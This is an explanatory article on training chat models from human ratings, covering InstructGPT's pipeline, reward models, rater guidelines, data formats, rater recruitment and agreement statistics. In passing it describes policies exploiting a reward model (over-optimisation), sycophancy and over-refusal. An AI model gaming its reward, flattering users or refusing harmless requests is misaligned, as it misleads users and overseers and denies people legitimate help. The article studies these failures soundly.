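# Training chat models on human ratings to make them factual, polite and safe

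## How chat models are trained and where human ratings enter

A chat model is a computer program that answers written messages in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Developers build such a model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, including many web pages. Human ratings enter in post-training, a much smaller phase in which developers shape how the model responds to people. Developers pay people to compare, score or correct the model's answers, then train it to give answers that people rate highly. The aim is an assistant that gets its facts right, treats users courteously and does not help anyone do harm.

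Researchers call the people who do this work labelers, annotators or crowdworkers; "rater" covers them all. A comparison is a rater's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt (the text the user types). A correction is a rater's edit of an answer, or a written note of what is wrong with it. Preference data is the stored collection of comparisons, scores and corrections.

### Why predicting web text is not enough

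A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = −Σ log p(next token | all earlier tokens)

The token that actually came next adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. To write text, the program draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats.

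Nothing in this formula refers to truth, courtesy or safety. It penalizes the model as much for failing to predict a popular myth as for failing to predict a fact, and the web contains plenty of insults and dangerous advice, which the model also learns to predict. The model may not even answer a question, because on a web page "How should I treat a burn?" may precede either good medical advice or nine more questions from the same quiz. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called the pretraining objective misaligned because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely".

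Careful prompting closes part of the gap. A user can place a few examples of good answers before the question, and the model will tend to continue the pattern. Two members of the OpenAI team competed to write the best prompt of this kind for GPT-3, the company's 2020 model. Each had an hour, and the winning prompt improved GPT-3's answers considerably, though less than further training did.

This further training, called fine-tuning, continues to adjust the same parameters on a small, deliberately chosen set of data. Researchers call the model at this stage the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. A pretrained model can already produce both good and bad answers, and much of what fine-tuning does is move probability towards the good ones. Consistent with this, Ouyang and colleagues found that their tuned model could summarise computer code and sometimes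 followed instructions in other languages, although more than 96% of their data was in English. GPT-3 could also do these things, but only with more careful prompting.

### The three stages of InstructGPT

OpenAI named the resulting models InstructGPT, and the method used to train them became standard in the field. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters. They had to write the first prompts themselves, because people rarely gave plain GPT-3 anything that looked like an instruction. Most of the prompts, however, came from customers trying out earlier versions of the models on an OpenAI web page. About 46% of the customers' prompts were requests to generate text, such as a short story. Open questions made up 12%, brainstorming 11% and chat 8%.

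Raters first wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts to show what the model should do. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. This step uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, and only the text is different. After one pass through the raters' answers, the model was already getting worse at predicting answers it had not seen. Even so, OpenAI ran 16 passes, because raters preferred the answers of the model trained for longer.

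OpenAI next collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. Raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. Ranking K answers produces K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four answers yield 6 and nine yield 36. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second language model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. It is trained to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher number than the rejected one. The trained reward model predicts how raters would judge answers that no rater has seen.

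The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn higher rewards. It used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. The policy wrote an answer to each prompt, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although at this stage the feedback reaches the policy only through the reward model.

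The reward model only approximates the raters' judgement, so a policy trained too hard against it can learn to give poor answers that score well. This is called over-optimisation. To limit it, OpenAI added a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for drifting from the supervised model it started as. A coefficient, β, sets the size of the penalty, and a smaller β allows more drift. Developers can also repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons of the new policy's answers and training a new reward model on them. OpenAI did some of this, but most of its comparisons were of answers from the supervised models.

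Two methods with fewer steps use the same preference data. In best-of-N, the developer leaves the policy unchanged, draws N answers to each prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on the comparisons without building a separate reward model.

OpenAI tested InstructGPT by having raters judge answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. The raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters chose InstructGPT over GPT-3 in 85% of cases, and in 71% of cases when GPT-3's prompt included example answers.

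Ouyang and colleagues checked several of the reasons to doubt this result. Customers had written the test prompts for InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3. The raters' own preferences had been used to train InstructGPT, but a separate group who had supplied no training data favoured it at about the same rate. Extra training alone does not explain the gain either. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, and raters preferred InstructGPT to these models in 78% and 79% of cases respectively. A remaining weakness is that the raters had not written the customers' prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted.

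Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. Mixing pretraining text into the last stage of training recovered much of this loss. InstructGPT still made things up, hedged at length over simple questions and missed false premises in users' requests.

### Origins

InstructGPT combined ideas from several earlier projects. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, asked which clip showed better behaviour, and trained a reward model on the choices. This let them teach behaviour that is easy to recognise but hard to specify in a formula. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language in 2020, with raters comparing summaries of the same text.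 In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that a language assistant should be "helpful, honest, and harmless", a goal that many later projects adopted. OpenAI published InstructGPT in early 2022 and released ChatGPT, which it had trained in nearly the same way, on November 30 of that year.

### What raters are asked to judge

Ouyang and colleagues adopted Askell's three terms and gave each a working definition. A helpful model helps users accomplish their task, including by inferring what they meant when an instruction is vague. An honest model does not fabricate information or mislead. A harmless model causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment.

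Honesty is the hardest of these to rate because it depends on whether a model says what it believes, and a rater sees only the answer. OpenAI's team could not read the model's beliefs, so it instead measured factuality, which is whether the model's statements are true. A model that learned a wrong date from its training data and repeats it is honest but not factual. A hallucination is a failure of factuality in which the model presents a fabricated or unsupported statement as fact.

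Harmlessness, which developers often call safety, means that a chat model does not produce abusive content or give dangerous help. It was also hard to rate. OpenAI first asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone might use the text. OpenAI replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer denigrates a protected group or contains violent content.

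Politeness means a respectful tone, free of insult and condescension. It is not one of the three words. The closest item on OpenAI's rating form was whether an answer would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. Politeness deserves separate treatment because a rater can recognise a rude sentence at a glance, while checking a medical claim may take an hour, and a polite answer can still be false or dangerous.

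These traits conflict, most plainly when a user asks for something harmful. OpenAI had its raters prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when judging the final models. It acknowledged leaving the harder design decisions for later. Training harder for one trait also causes failures in another. One such failure is over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Another is sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

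### Human ratings in late 2026

For some years after ChatGPT's release, human preference was the main reward available for training a general assistant, and its limits were well known. In August 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described the reward model as "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He argued that it measures what looks good to people and that the model being trained soon learns to exploit it. He contrasted this with chess and Go, where winning is a clear reward, and noted that nobody had yet convincingly shown reinforcement learning on that kind of reward across open-ended language tasks.

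Developers have since found such rewards for some tasks. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run code against tests, and reward the model for being right whether or not the answer looks good. Developers also use AI feedback, in which a model judges answers in place of a human rater, usually by following written rules. Human ratings are now one signal among several, and they matter most where no program can settle the question, as with the tone of a reply or the quality of a summary. Google makes a similar division in its services for business customers. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends human comparisons for subjective preferences that are hard to capture in labels. The customer supplies a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, the same kind of data that OpenAI collected for InstructGPT. Google sells reinforcement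 learning as a separate option.

It is difficult to tell from what the leading developers publish how much they still rely on raters for their own models. European law requires a summary of training data, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists web text, conversations from products such as ChatGPT (subject to users' privacy settings), synthetic data from earlier GPT models, and material created by OpenAI, its vendors and "experienced professionals". It does not mention ratings or comparisons, but this is only weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped using them, because the official form has no question about ratings and either the conversations or the vendors' material could include them. The brief section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, explains that reinforcement learning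 teaches the model to reason before it answers and to follow the company's policies, but not who or what judges the answers.

Anthropic's description is also general. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. The card also has a separate section on crowd workers, so Anthropic's account of its models still includes paid human labour. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in the training summary for the newer Fable 5.2.

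Google has been the most explicit about training on human preferences. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, lists "human-preference data" among the materials for post-training, and Google repeats the phrase in its training summary for Gemma 4, a 2026 model that anyone can download. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers the current flagship, places model training first among the safety measures, ahead of safeguards that operate while the model is in use. However, Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 index of AI developers' openness, gave Google a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires data. In its reply, the company mentioned human preference data, but about its methods it wrote only that it uses "most of these industry methods".

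## Instructing raters and collecting their judgements

In 2022, three developers gave raters very different guidance on what should make one answer better than another. Anthropic left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmless" largely to its raters. OpenAI gave its raters definitions, examples and a list of yes/no questions. DeepMind divided good behaviour into specific rules and asked raters about each rule separately.

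### What developers tell raters to reward

Anthropic's raters held open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn they chose between two possible replies, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they mostly let raters interpret the key terms as they saw fit. They expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. They also hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as worthwhile as a smaller one with stricter checks. This approach is quick to set up and suits any topic, but it leaves the developer unsure what standard each rater applied. Anthropic's researchers later found that they agreed with their raters only about 63% of the time.

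Anthropic gave raters some guidance on honesty. It told them that "lying isn't helpful", and in longer instructions it asked them to check specific claims and never reward a false one. In one worked example, a user asked the cost of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. Anthropic called a reply of $317 "terrible", because the model had no access to the fare, and praised a reply that included this caveat and gave a rough estimate. Yet raters often preferred replies containing broken web links, which they could have caught with one click. Bai and colleagues had not expected raters to do much fact-checking. Telling raters to check facts seems to achieve little unless they also have the time and a reason to do it.

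OpenAI gave its InstructGPT raters more detailed instructions. For helpfulness, it asked them to reward answers to the question the user meant to ask, and to remember that "football" does not mean American football everywhere. For truthfulness, it gave the example of a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, where a good answer corrects the false premise instead of saying that the matter is not totally clear. Raters also answered yes/no questions about each response, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, made something up, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement.

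These labels record what is wrong with an answer, which a preference alone does not. They allowed OpenAI to report that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more often than GPT-3 and invented facts less often. Most of the other problems on the form came up too rarely to show a reliable difference between models. Ouyang and colleagues also revised the instructions and labels as they learned what they wanted to measure, so some prompts lack labels that others have. They dropped the question of whether an answer was "potentially harmful". That depends on how OpenAI's customer meant to use the answer, which the raters could not know. A toxic sentence, for example, does harm in a customer-facing chatbot but is useful to someone building a toxicity filter.

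DeepMind wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, a research chat model that could search the web and quote its sources. One rule was "Do not pretend to have a human identity". Deciding whether a reply breaks that rule is a much narrower task than deciding whether it is harmful. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that asking about each rule separately produced more targeted judgements and let DeepMind train automatic detectors of rule-breaking more efficiently. But raters have more questions to answer, and a reply can do harm without breaking any listed rule, as some of Sparrow's did. Someone also has to choose the rules. Google DeepMind (2022) called its set preliminary and wanted policymakers, social scientists and other experts to help develop a better one.

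Detailed written guidelines have since become normal in commercial data collection. Nathan Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, describes them as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. NVIDIA, which published a recent set in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), asked raters to consider five aspects of every answer: correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. Each has a scale from 1 to 5, with a definition of every point. Raters also tick boxes for particular faults, including an unwarranted refusal.

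Even guidelines this detailed do not fully determine what raters pay attention to. NVIDIA ranked length near the bottom of its criteria and told raters that it should usually have no direct effect on their preference. Yet the team found words about length in 31% of the short reasons raters wrote for their choices, compared with 49% for correctness. Some of those mentions are legitimate, because the guidelines treat irrelevant padding as a fault in clarity.

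### What happens when traits conflict

Even when each trait is defined, raters need to know which to prioritize when an answer can satisfy only one of them. OpenAI, as described above, put helpfulness first when raters produced training data and reversed the order for its final evaluation. It did not put safety first in training because that would have required teaching the model to refuse some requests, and OpenAI had not worked out how to do so. It expected different applications to need different limits, and worried that a model trained to refuse would also turn down innocent requests.

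In its evaluation instructions, OpenAI told raters to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer unless the other was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a high-stakes subject such as medicine, law, therapy or a loan application. If two answers were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, raters were to ask themselves which was more likely to harm the user, and mark a tie if they could not tell. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that raters imagine which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

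Anthropic had raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness in separate tasks, so they did not have to weigh one against the other. In the harmlessness task, raters deliberately provoked the model and picked the worse reply. Separate tasks are easier for raters to understand, but the developer still has to balance the two traits later by deciding how much of each kind of data to train on.

In its 2025 guidelines, NVIDIA ranked overall helpfulness first, followed by correctness, clarity, length and complexity. Under correctness, it listed following the user's instructions before factual accuracy. The ranking omits safety because Wang and colleagues filtered out unsafe prompts and told raters to skip any that remained, even a request for bomb ingredients presented as research for a novel. Developers who train on this dataset will need other data to teach a model when and how to refuse.

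Instructions to raters rarely treat politeness as a separate criterion. OpenAI included kindness and respect under harmlessness. Anthropic told raters that the assistant should always be polite and friendly, and should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. NVIDIA's five aspects don't include courtesy, so a rater who dislikes an answer's tone can express this only through the overall score.

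### Seven ways to record a judgement

The form in which raters give a judgement determines how much of it survives as data. NVIDIA's guidelines contain a convenient example. A user asks who won Euro 2024, the men's European football championship, which Spain won by beating England in Berlin on July 14. The guidelines give answers A and B, and C and D are added here:

- **A:** Spain won, on July 13 in Munich.
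- **B:** England won, on July 14 in Berlin.
- **C:** Spain won, on July 14 in Berlin.
- **D:** The model's knowledge ends in May 2023, so it cannot name the winner.

NVIDIA wants raters to prefer A to B, even though A contains two errors and B only one, because B's error concerns what the user asked. The table shows how a rater might handle this prompt in each format. The scores are invented.

| Format | What the person does | What the developer stores |
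|---|---|---|
| Pair | Picks A over B | A beat B |
| Pair with strength | Marks A as "better", but not "much better" | A beat B, with a strength of 2 out of 3 |
| Ranking | Orders the answers C, A, D, B | Six comparisons: C over A, D and B; A over D and B; D over B |
| Score | Rates each answer from 1 to 7 | C 7, A 4, D 3, B 1 |
| Edit | Corrects the date and city in A | The original A and the corrected version |
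| Critique | Writes that A has the right winner but the wrong date and city | The written comment, attached to A |
| Thumbs | As a user, clicks thumbs-up under A | A was approved |

A simple pair is the least informative comparison format. It records that a rater preferred answer A to answer B, but not that A contained two errors. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in preference data is often better than the alternative shown but still incorrect. A model can still learn from such a pair because it learns from the difference between the answers.

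Recording the strength of a preference separates a clear win from a near tie, but developers do not always keep this information. Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, and told raters to click near the middle if two replies were equally good or bad. It then threw out the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal. NVIDIA stores a number from −3, meaning the first answer is much better, to +3, meaning the second is much better. Three to five raters judge each pair. Suppose five raters score a pair −3, −3, −2, −1 and +2. NVIDIA keeps the three scores that agree most closely (−3, −3 and −2), averages them and rounds the result to −3. If the closest three differ by more than two points, it discards the pair. It also discards a pair if any rater considered neither answer valid. These filters remove careless ratings and possibly some honest disagreement.

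By ranking four answers, a rater produces six comparisons with little more work than reading them. The rater must also settle harder questions, such as whether A should beat D. A names the right team but adds two false details, while D honestly admits ignorance but does not help the user. Under OpenAI's evaluation instructions, A would probably win because its errors are small and little depends on a football result. If the question had been about the dose of a drug, D's kind of answer should win. OpenAI had its raters score each answer before ranking them all, and encouraged ties between answers that seemed equally good.

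Scores are absolute, so they distinguish a pair of answers scored 7 and 6 from a pair scored 2 and 1, although both pairs yield the same comparison. Developers usually train on comparisons and keep scores as supplementary information, but they can also convert scores into comparisons. With UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset scored by GPT-4, developers paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one.

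Edits and critiques show where an answer went wrong. This matters more as answers get longer, because a low accuracy score doesn't show where the mistake is in an answer of several thousand words. Anthropic let some of its raters rewrite a reply, then stored the rewritten version as the winner of a comparison with the original. These comparisons made up less than 10% of the data from the last phase of the project. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a companion dataset from NVIDIA, collects both formats on a larger scale, with critiques of 81,642 answers and human edits of 14,461. Each critique runs from 50 to 250 words and opens with a verdict, from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". A critique of A might call it partially helpful, then confirm that Spain won and correct the date and city.

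NVIDIA gave the critiques to a different group of people, who edited the answers. It left out answers that most critics had found perfect, since there was nothing to fix, and those they had found useless, since an editor would have to start again. Early in the project, many editors ignored the critiques and made the changes they thought necessary. When the researchers examined these disagreements, the critics were right much more often. Wang and colleagues suspect that the editors had a motive to overlook serious problems, because fixing them meant more work. The lengths of the edits fit this explanation, since deleting text is easier than writing it. In 3,274 cases with both a bad edit and a later good one, the bad edits shortened the answer by 122 characters on average, while the good ones lengthened it by 33.

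Developers get thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings almost for free, because users click them while doing something else. Users rate one answer without seeing an alternative, and they usually don't give a reason. A user who only wanted the winner's name may approve of A without noticing the errors, and another may give D a thumbs-down for being honest. Some companies also show users two answers and ask which they prefer. Lambert once received two nearly identical answers from ChatGPT, and uses the example to show how noisy such choices can be. Some applications use these choices for training, and others only to compare models.

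### Recruiting, screening and paying raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies raters. It screened candidates with a four-part test. In the first two parts, candidates flagged sensitive content and ranked answers, and OpenAI compared their judgements with those of its researchers. In the third, they wrote answers to delicate prompts, and researchers scored these answers from 1 to 7. In the fourth, they listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. OpenAI asked this because it could not legally hire by demographic group. As a rough guide, it looked for 75% agreement on the first two parts and a score of 6 on the third, but the final choice was subjective.

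It is unclear how much the screening achieved. A second group of raters, who had not taken the test, agreed with one another at least as often as the screened group did. But OpenAI designed the test mainly to find people alert to sensitive material, and agreement on ordinary prompts is a poor measure of that alertness.

Anthropic put much less effort into screening. It began with US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who held the site's "Masters" qualification. About 20 of them had produced some 80% of the data, so the team reviewed only those. It read their conversations and kept the people who wrote well and raised varied, sophisticated subjects, expecting them to be good judges of answers too. It did not select them on the quality of their choices. Having so few people make most of the judgements rather weakens the appeal to the wisdom of crowds.

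Researchers normally check raters by labelling a small sample themselves, mixing it into the raters' work and seeing who matches their answers. Anthropic avoided this because each rater sees different material in open-ended conversations, and the models kept changing. The team tried having raters review one another's conversations, but those who chose difficult subjects got lower agreement scores because the replies were harder to tell apart. A simple agreement check would have penalised some of the most useful contributors. The theory that good writers make good judges remained untested, and the raters' low agreement with Anthropic's researchers gives some reason to doubt it.

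Mechanical Turk pays by the task, which encourages short conversations, whereas Anthropic could pay its Upwork raters by the hour. Anthropic found it easier to get very high-quality conversations from the Upwork raters, but the Mechanical Turk workers, a group of similar size, supplied 80 to 85% of each week's comparisons. Anthropic aimed to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage, and raised the rate per task when raters pointed out that one of the models was slow to reply.

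Other accounts of raters' working conditions from the period are also favourable. DeepMind gave Sparrow's raters tutorials and comprehension checks, followed a living-wage policy and surveyed their well-being. In an anonymous OpenAI survey, which only 19 raters answered, most said they enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, although some found the tasks repetitive. All of these accounts come from the companies that commissioned the work.

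### Why the data needs refreshing

Anthropic changed the models its raters talked to during the project. The first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons came from an early model that had not been trained on ratings. For the next 52,000, the team used best-of-N, usually choosing from 16 replies. In the last phase, which lasted about five weeks, it trained new reward models and policies roughly every week and gave the policies to the raters, which added 22,000 comparisons.

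Bai and colleagues collected fresh comparisons of the policy's current answers because a reward model is least reliable on answers better than those it learned from. A policy in training produces more and more of those answers, and the reward model's scores then become a poor guide to what people would prefer. Reinforcement learning also makes a model's answers less varied, which risked narrowing the data, so the team showed raters answers from several versions of the policy at once.

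Anthropic trained two models with identical settings to test whether the newer data helped because it was better or because there was more of it. One model learned from 44,000 comparisons of the early model's replies, and the other from 44,000 comparisons drawn equally from the three phases. Raters clearly preferred the second model, so the benefit did not come from a larger dataset. The experiment covered only helpfulness, and it does not separate the effect of the weekly updates from that of the best-of-N data. Anthropic also suspected that its raters had improved during the project, which could account for part of the gain.

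Commercial contracts now normally require weekly delivery. In Lambert's account, a typical contract lasts six weeks, and about $500,000 is a small order. Developers expect to discard more of the early batches while they and the supplier refine the instructions, and they hope the model will improve by the fourth or fifth week. A developer who is not ready cannot easily postpone, because suppliers book specialists in mathematics and coding weeks ahead, so some teams end up paying for comparisons of answers from a model they no longer trust.

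Teams without that kind of budget can use open datasets, but few exist. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Standard contracts often forbid publication. He names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of this kind. Its latest set has 40,476 comparisons covering general questions, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. The answers come from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, so a developer who uses the set today is training on judgements of other, older models. Lambert thinks such data is less effective than comparisons of answers from the developer's own current model, but concedes that this is not well documented.

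### Specialists, suppliers and raters who use AI

As models have become more capable, ordinary raters have found it harder to judge their work, and developers have turned to people with relevant expertise. For its 2025 dataset, NVIDIA required raters to have a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for programming, and fluency for other languages. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Wang and colleagues observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists, directly or through suppliers, even though these companies had the strongest models, and took this as a sign that specialists' judgements remain valuable. Lambert adds that much of the current demand is for people to write prompts and devise tasks at the limit of what models can do, which is different from comparing answers.

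Most of these raters work for a supplier, so the developer may know little about how they are trained or managed. Such differences may have affected NVIDIA's data. Scale AI's raters mostly judged one answer clearly better than the other, while raters at Translated, the firm that handled other languages, more often recorded a slight preference or gave opposing ratings that cancelled out. NVIDIA's researchers suggested that Scale AI might train its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts. The prompts in other languages may also have been easier, so that the answers differed less in quality. The published data doesn't show which explanation is right.

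There is less recent public evidence on raters' working conditions than there is from 2022. Lambert describes data collection as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and considers it an open question who the raters are and how their workplace influences their judgements. He does report that relations between suppliers and developers can be poor, and that some suppliers failed to deliver what they had promised until developers threatened legal or financial action.

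A rater under time pressure can also ask a chat model which answer is better. NVIDIA let its raters search the internet to check facts but prohibited them from using language models. If raters break such a rule, the developer unknowingly pays specialist rates for AI feedback, and the ratings inherit the model's biases. GPT-4, for example, tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. Wang and colleagues do not report how many raters ignored the ban, which would have been difficult to enforce among thousands of people working through two suppliers. NVIDIA's editors tended to find fewer faults when faults meant more work, which is a reason not to assume that all the raters complied.

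## Checking whether the ratings measure real and shared preferences

When two raters disagree about which answer is better, one of them may have made a mistake, they may want different things from a chat model, or neither may have had a preference until they had to choose. The stored comparisons look the same in all three cases. Developers need to know which kind of disagreement they have before training on it, because adding raters helps only with independent mistakes.

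### What agreement rates imply

Developers usually begin by measuring how often two people choose the same answer. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time. They calculated this from about 320 comparisons and suspected that the sample was a poor one, because their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% agreement among the raters who supplied InstructGPT's training data, and 77.3% among a separate group who supplied none of it. Researchers on OpenAI's earlier summarisation project had agreed with one another 73% of the time.

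A simple model converts these figures into an estimate of how accurate each rater is. Suppose that one answer in every pair really is better, and that each rater picks it with probability p, independently of the other rater. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate a is:

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. For a = 0.63, each person picks the better answer about 75.5% of the time. A majority of three raters is right when at least two of them are, which has a probability of p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 85%.

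| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Implied accuracy of one rater | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 75.5% | 85% |
| InstructGPT's training raters | 72.6% | 84% | 93% |
| InstructGPT's held-out raters | 77.3% | 87% | 95% |

Anthropic's figure fits the model least well because it measures agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, who may not be equally accurate. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, 63% agreement would mean the crowdworkers were right only 66% of the time.

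OpenAI had only one rater judge most InstructGPT comparisons, so it couldn't take a majority vote. A reward model can still average out independent mistakes because it learns from many thousands of judgements. This may be why Anthropic's largest reward model, which was trained only on crowdworkers' judgements, agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

### Why a majority does not cure a shared error

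The equation has a second solution. Raters who picked the better answer only 24.5% of the time would also agree 63% of the time, because they would usually be wrong together. Raters are unlikely to be this bad overall, but they can be on particular kinds of question. Suppose an answer repeats a popular myth, and each rater has only a 40% chance of preferring the correct alternative. Adding raters then makes the majority less likely to be right. A majority of three will be right 35% of the time, and a majority of 25 only 15% of the time.

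Raters can share tastes as well as false beliefs. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025), a critique of RLHF, cites experiments by Wu and Aji in which people rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Raters also give incorrect answers high ratings because they like answers that agree with the user and have difficulty spotting convincing errors.

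High agreement within a team of raters is weak evidence that the team is right. OpenAI divided its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The small gap shows that the raters had much in common, possibly including their mistakes. To detect shared mistakes, a developer needs to compare the ratings with something outside the team, such as a specialist's verdict or the known answer to a question.

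### Ratings with no stable preference behind them

The calculation above also assumes that raters have a preference to report. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research to argue that many do not, especially on questions about values. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Later experiments showed that people choose differently when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die.

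Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds. Their examples come from people who scored the same answer more than once, on a scale of 1 to 100.

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
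| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the rating cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion, carelessness or a faulty form | A reply that merely repeated the user's question scored 47 and 1 | Fix the form or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Train on it, and preserve real differences between people |

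The examples come from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people chatted with language models and scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person scored the same answer to the same prompt twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points. The average gap was 35 points. The researchers read each case and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

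They chose these cases because the scores had changed, so, as they acknowledge, the proportions cannot show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. More broadly, they report that 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM received inconsistent scores, but in more than half of those 136 the two answers were not identical and may have deserved different scores. The "Hello" example has another possible explanation, because PRISM shows people up to four answers at once and a plain greeting may look worse beside a warmer one.

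The second test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 raters scored how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made what the researchers considered the same request in different words. Raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In four other pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly more harmful, and raters reversed the expected order by more than 15 points 7.9% of the time. This is better evidence than the PRISM cases because it includes the consistent ratings too, but it covers only seven pairs, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. The rewording may also have changed the intent that raters inferred, since one version of the reactor request asks how to maximise power output, which some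 may have found less sinister.

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency changes the final verdict. For this they used another measure, which does not involve repeated questions. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within a theme ÷ expected variance of random sets of that rater's scores

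Ghafouri and colleagues used a ratio to measure how inconsistently each rater scored prompts on the same theme. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores are as scattered as scores picked at random. Raters with ratios below the median scored prompts as more harmful than raters with ratios above it, by 13.2 points on average. The team also simulated five-rater panels that decided by majority whether a prompt was harmful, and they report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

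This shows that a small panel's verdict depends heavily on who is on it. It is weaker evidence that the excluded raters were unreliable, because someone who gives every prompt about self-harm a score of 95 has a very low ratio, while someone who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones has a higher one. The simulation also removed half of the raters, and using only the less consistent half flipped verdicts too, on 11 prompts compared with 17. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering would produce a better reward model.

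They also concede that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. In both their datasets, raters gave scores on a long scale, often about contentious subjects, whereas much preference data consists of choices between two concrete answers. Their doubts apply most strongly to harmfulness, political neutrality, emotional support and controversial advice. Developers should be more cautious about a single rating on these subjects than about a rater's choice between working and broken code.
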